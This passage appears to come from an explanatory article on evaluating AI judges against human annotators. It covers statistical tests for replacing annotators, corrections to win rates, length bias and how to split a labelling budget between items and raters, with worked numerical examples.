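Suppose the judge matches the other annotators better than the left-out person does on 15 of 100 items, the person does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 80% and the person 85%. With the allowance for experts, the judge has to beat 65%, and it clearly does (p is about 0.007). With the allowance for crowdworkers, it has to beat 75%, and 100 items are too few to show that it does (p is about 0.2).

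A judge can therefore count as beating an annotator while doing slightly worse. That is reasonable if cheap labels are worth a small loss of quality, but the suggested allowance is largest for experts, whose work often includes tasks where mistakes matter most. The outcome also depends heavily on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, almost every judge passed on almost every dataset with an allowance above 30 points, and almost none did with one below 5. They accept any value that researchers can justify, including by how serious mistakes would be.

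### Six models on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2024. The last two couldn't process images, so only four models took part in the two image tasks. These are the results with plain instructions:

| Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
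| Assess emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Choose between two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Answer questions about framing in climate articles | 4 skilled annotators | 5 of 6 |
| Identify sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled annotators | 2 of 6 |
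| Infer star ratings from restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Score features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled annotators | 2 of 4 |
| Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |

Some models also passed the test on summaries when their instructions included four labelled examples. Calderon and colleagues therefore report that, with the best instructions, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which annotators chose between two models' responses.

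GPT-4o matched the human majority on 68% of the MT-Bench items but beat none of the three experts, even with the 20-point allowance. Each expert had labelled about 82 items, and a rough calculation suggests that a judge exactly as good as the experts would usually have passed with that many. GPT-4o was therefore probably somewhat worse than the experts. This fits Haldar and Hockenmaier's finding that GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench annotators slightly less than the annotators agreed with each other.

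Passing the test can also be weak evidence of a judge's quality when one label is much more common than the others. In the summary dataset, experts gave the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral passed the test for factual consistency because its marks were skewed in the same way, although its marks for summaries had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. A judge that gave every summary top marks would do well on the test without telling good summaries from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight. Preference labels are less vulnerable to this problem if researchers shuffle the order of the responses, since A and B should then win about equally often.

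Results also varied within datasets. All the models passed when judging how sensitive a response to queer youth was, but all failed on four of the other nine qualities. Researchers therefore need to test a judge on each question they plan to use it for.

### When people barely agree

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, used part of the test to check GPT-5 mini as a judge of persuasive writing. They had a language model write arguments for banning single-use plastics and selected 50 pairs. 288 people recruited through Prolific each chose the more persuasive argument in ten pairs, and ties were not allowed. Each pair received about 58 votes.

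On average, two participants agreed on 56.0% of pairs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. The judge matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs. Its advantage probability, the share of comparisons in which it did at least as well as the person left out, was 0.841. With only ten pairs per person, the test could not reliably show whether the judge beat any one participant. Bamberger and colleagues therefore call the share of participants the judge beat uninformative and don't report whether it passed the test.

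An advantage probability of 0.841 sounds like a large lead over people, but ties count in the judge's favour. With only two possible answers, the judge loses only if it chooses the less popular argument and the left-out participant chooses the more popular one. Participants chose the more popular argument 65.2% of the time, which makes it possible to estimate how other judges would have scored:

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Advantage probability |
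|---|---|---|
| A coin | 50% | About 0.67 |
| Another participant | 65% | About 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72% | 0.841 |
| A judge that always picks the more popular argument | 100% | 1 |

GPT-5 mini did somewhat better than another participant would have. But with 50 pairs, its 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Bamberger and colleagues compare the 72.0% with the 56.0%, but only the 72.0% measures agreement with a majority. Their figures imply that the judge would agree with a single participant about 61% of the time.

 

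Even a full pass would show only that a judge can replace one annotator. When people barely agree, one annotator is a poor guide to what most people think. If people split 65 to 35 on every pair, a vote among three participants would match the wider majority about 72% of the time, as often as GPT-5 mini does. Five participants would match it about 76% of the time, and more would do better. Running the same judge more times would help less, because it would repeat most of its mistakes.

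Passing the test also wouldn't show why the judge agrees with people. Across the arguments on plastics, length alone explained about 48% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's scores. Bamberger and colleagues don't report how well length predicted participants' choices. If participants also tended to choose longer arguments, a judge that did little more than compare lengths could have matched the majority fairly often.

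The strength of the judge's preference poorly predicted how much people agreed with each other. On the pairs with the largest score gaps, the judge would prefer the higher-scoring argument at least 88% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. Participants agreed with each other 58.3% of the time on those pairs and 58.4% of the time on the pairs with the smallest gaps, although each group contained only 16 or 17 pairs.

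Low agreement among the human annotators can make the test harder or easier to pass. In simulations, Calderon and colleagues found that noisy annotators make a difference harder to detect, so a judge needs more items to pass. With enough items, however, a judge can beat careless annotators just by being more consistent. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how often the annotators agreed and, if agreement is low, using an allowance of at most 10 points. The choice of annotators also matters, because a judge may represent one group of people better than another.

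### Correcting a win rate

An AI judge that makes many mistakes can still give a useful win rate if researchers know how often it makes each kind. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 that corrects for errors in screening tests. People first label a small sample of pairs that the judge has also labelled. Researchers then calculate how often the judge detects a true win, where people preferred the model under evaluation, and how often it detects a true loss. The formula is

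corrected win rate = (observed win rate + share of losses detected − 1) / (share of wins detected + share of losses detected − 1)

Suppose the judge detects 85% of true wins and 70% of true losses, and reports a win rate of 60%. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.70 − 1), or about 54.5%. In 1,000 comparisons, the model would have about 545 true wins and 455 true losses. The judge would count about 463 of those wins and 137 of those losses as wins, for a total of 600.

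These errors can change which model appears better. If people preferred a model in 40% of comparisons, the same judge would give it a win rate of 52%. The judge overstates true win rates below about 67% and understates higher ones.

The correction adds uncertainty because researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates. Suppose they do so from 100 true wins and 100 true losses. The table compares the margins of error, using the standard approximation:

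| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI labels, uncorrected | 60% | ±3 points |
| 1,000 AI labels, corrected with 200 human labels | 54.5% | ±12 points |
| Unlimited AI labels, corrected with 200 human labels | 54.5% | ±10 points |
| 200 human labels from a random sample, without the judge | 54.5% | ±7 points |

The uncorrected result looks the most precise, but its interval doesn't include the true rate. The 200 human labels would give a better estimate on their own than when used to correct this judge. The analysis by Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that a judge must be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from human labels alone. That threshold applies when the true win rate is near 50% and the judge detects wins and losses equally well.

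None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to a set of instructions. The better method therefore depends on both the task and the judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also tested the correction on the win rates of six Chatbot Arena models, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They used a random 10% of the human-labelled pairs to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to check the result. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average error for all six models. But the 95% intervals were between 18 and 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

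### Judging a new model

Reusing old human labels for a new model would save the most money, but it is also when the correction's assumptions are most likely to fail. The correction still works if the new model's win rate differs from the old models', as long as the judge detects the same share of true wins and the same share of true losses as it did for the old models.

A simpler method adds the average difference between human and AI labels in the old sample to the new AI win rate. Suppose the true win rate was 75% in the old sample and is 50% for the new model. With the judge from the earlier example, the simpler method would give about 61%, while the formula would give the correct 50%.

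The formula fails if the judge's error rates are different on the new model. Suppose the new model writes longer answers, and the judge now detects 90% of its wins but only 55% of its losses. If the model's true win rate is 50%, the judge reports 67.5%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives about 68%, which is slightly worse than no correction. The judge would have reported 57.5% at the old error rates, so the change in error rates added 10 points, which the formula turns into an error of about 18 points.

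A judge's error rates are particularly likely to change when developers have trained the new model on the judge's preferences, but they can also change without such training. GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench annotators less often when the two models being compared were close in performance. Error rates measured on a mixed set of models would therefore make a judge look too accurate for comparing two close competitors.

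The Chatbot Arena test doesn't address this problem, because the pairs used for the correction and the pairs used to check it came from the same models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues discuss letting error rates vary with features such as length, but researchers would have to know which features matter. Collecting new human labels for each new model is safer, even if researchers use them only to check that the old error rates still hold.

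### Removing the effect of length

Developers can also try to correct for a judge's preference for a known cue. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, released in 2024, is a well-known early example. It uses a regression to estimate how much a difference in length affects the judge's choices, then calculates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline model's. This adjustment brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's.

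Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons, a lead of about 0.85 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the regression attributes 0.5 of that lead to length. Removing the length effect leaves a lead of 0.35, or a win rate of about 59%. But if half of the length effect came from useful detail, only 0.25 should be removed, and the fair win rate would be about 65%. The regression can't separate useful detail from padding when both make answers longer. A closer match with human votes suggests the adjustment helps overall, but the adjustment could still penalise a model whose longer answers really are better.

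Researchers can instead compare only responses of similar length. Bamberger and colleagues took 250 new arguments and 250 of the best earlier ones, and paired arguments whose lengths were within five characters of each other. Only 102 arguments from each group had a match, partly because the best earlier arguments tended to be long. GPT-5 mini picked the new argument in 68.0% of the comparisons, but that result applies only to the matched arguments.

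Neither method uses human labels to decide how much of the preference for length is a mistake. With human labels, reweighting a judge's attributes, as Cao and colleagues did, can keep the part of that preference that people share.

### How many people should label each item

All these checks depend on human labels, and researchers must choose between collecting a few labels on many items and many labels on a few items. Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. They built a simulator from five datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. It generated ratings for two models, one deliberately worse, to show which numbers of items and raters could reliably detect the difference.

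The usual one to five raters per item were often too few. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten, though about 1,000 ratings in total were often enough if researchers divided them well between items and raters. The Decoder also reports that many items with a few raters each worked better for measuring agreement with the majority, while fewer items with more raters each worked better for measuring how opinions were distributed.

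A simple calculation shows why. If N items each receive K labels, the variance of the overall average is

variance between items / N + variance among people on the same item / (N × K)

With a fixed budget, N × K stays the same, so adding people per item only makes the first term larger. Suppose researchers can afford 1,000 preference labels, and the share of people who prefer a model's response averages 50% across pairs, with a standard deviation of 20 points:

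| How they divide the labels | Margin of error for the overall win rate | Margin of error for the split on one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, 1 person each | ±3 points | Can't be estimated usefully |
| 100 pairs, 10 people each | ±5 points | About ±31 points |
| 10 pairs, 100 people each | ±13 points | About ±10 points |

One label per pair is best for estimating a win rate, but it can't show whether people were divided on a pair. Even ten people per pair give only a rough estimate of how divided people are. This makes it hard to check whether a judge's preferences are as strong as people's, as in the story study, which had only seven readers per pair.

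*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison between models more reproducible. This is consistent with the calculation, which covers only a simple average, because the best way to divide a budget between items and responses depends on the measure. Raters in the Google study's datasets also judged safety and offensiveness, so the study's figure of ten raters may not apply to choices between two responses.

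The argument study shows the trade-off. It collected roughly 2,880 votes on 50 pairs, which gave a fairly reliable majority on most pairs, but 50 pairs were too few to measure the judge's agreement precisely. Spreading the same number of votes over 288 pairs, with ten people on each, would have reduced the margin of error from about 12 points to 5. But if people's preferences split 65 to 35 on every pair, about one in six of the recorded majorities would have been wrong by chance, which would have made the judge look less accurate.

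*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for how individual raters differ makes apparent differences between models less statistically significant, so researchers need even more labels to confirm them. The analysis requires knowing which labels came from the same person, and public benchmarks often leave that out.
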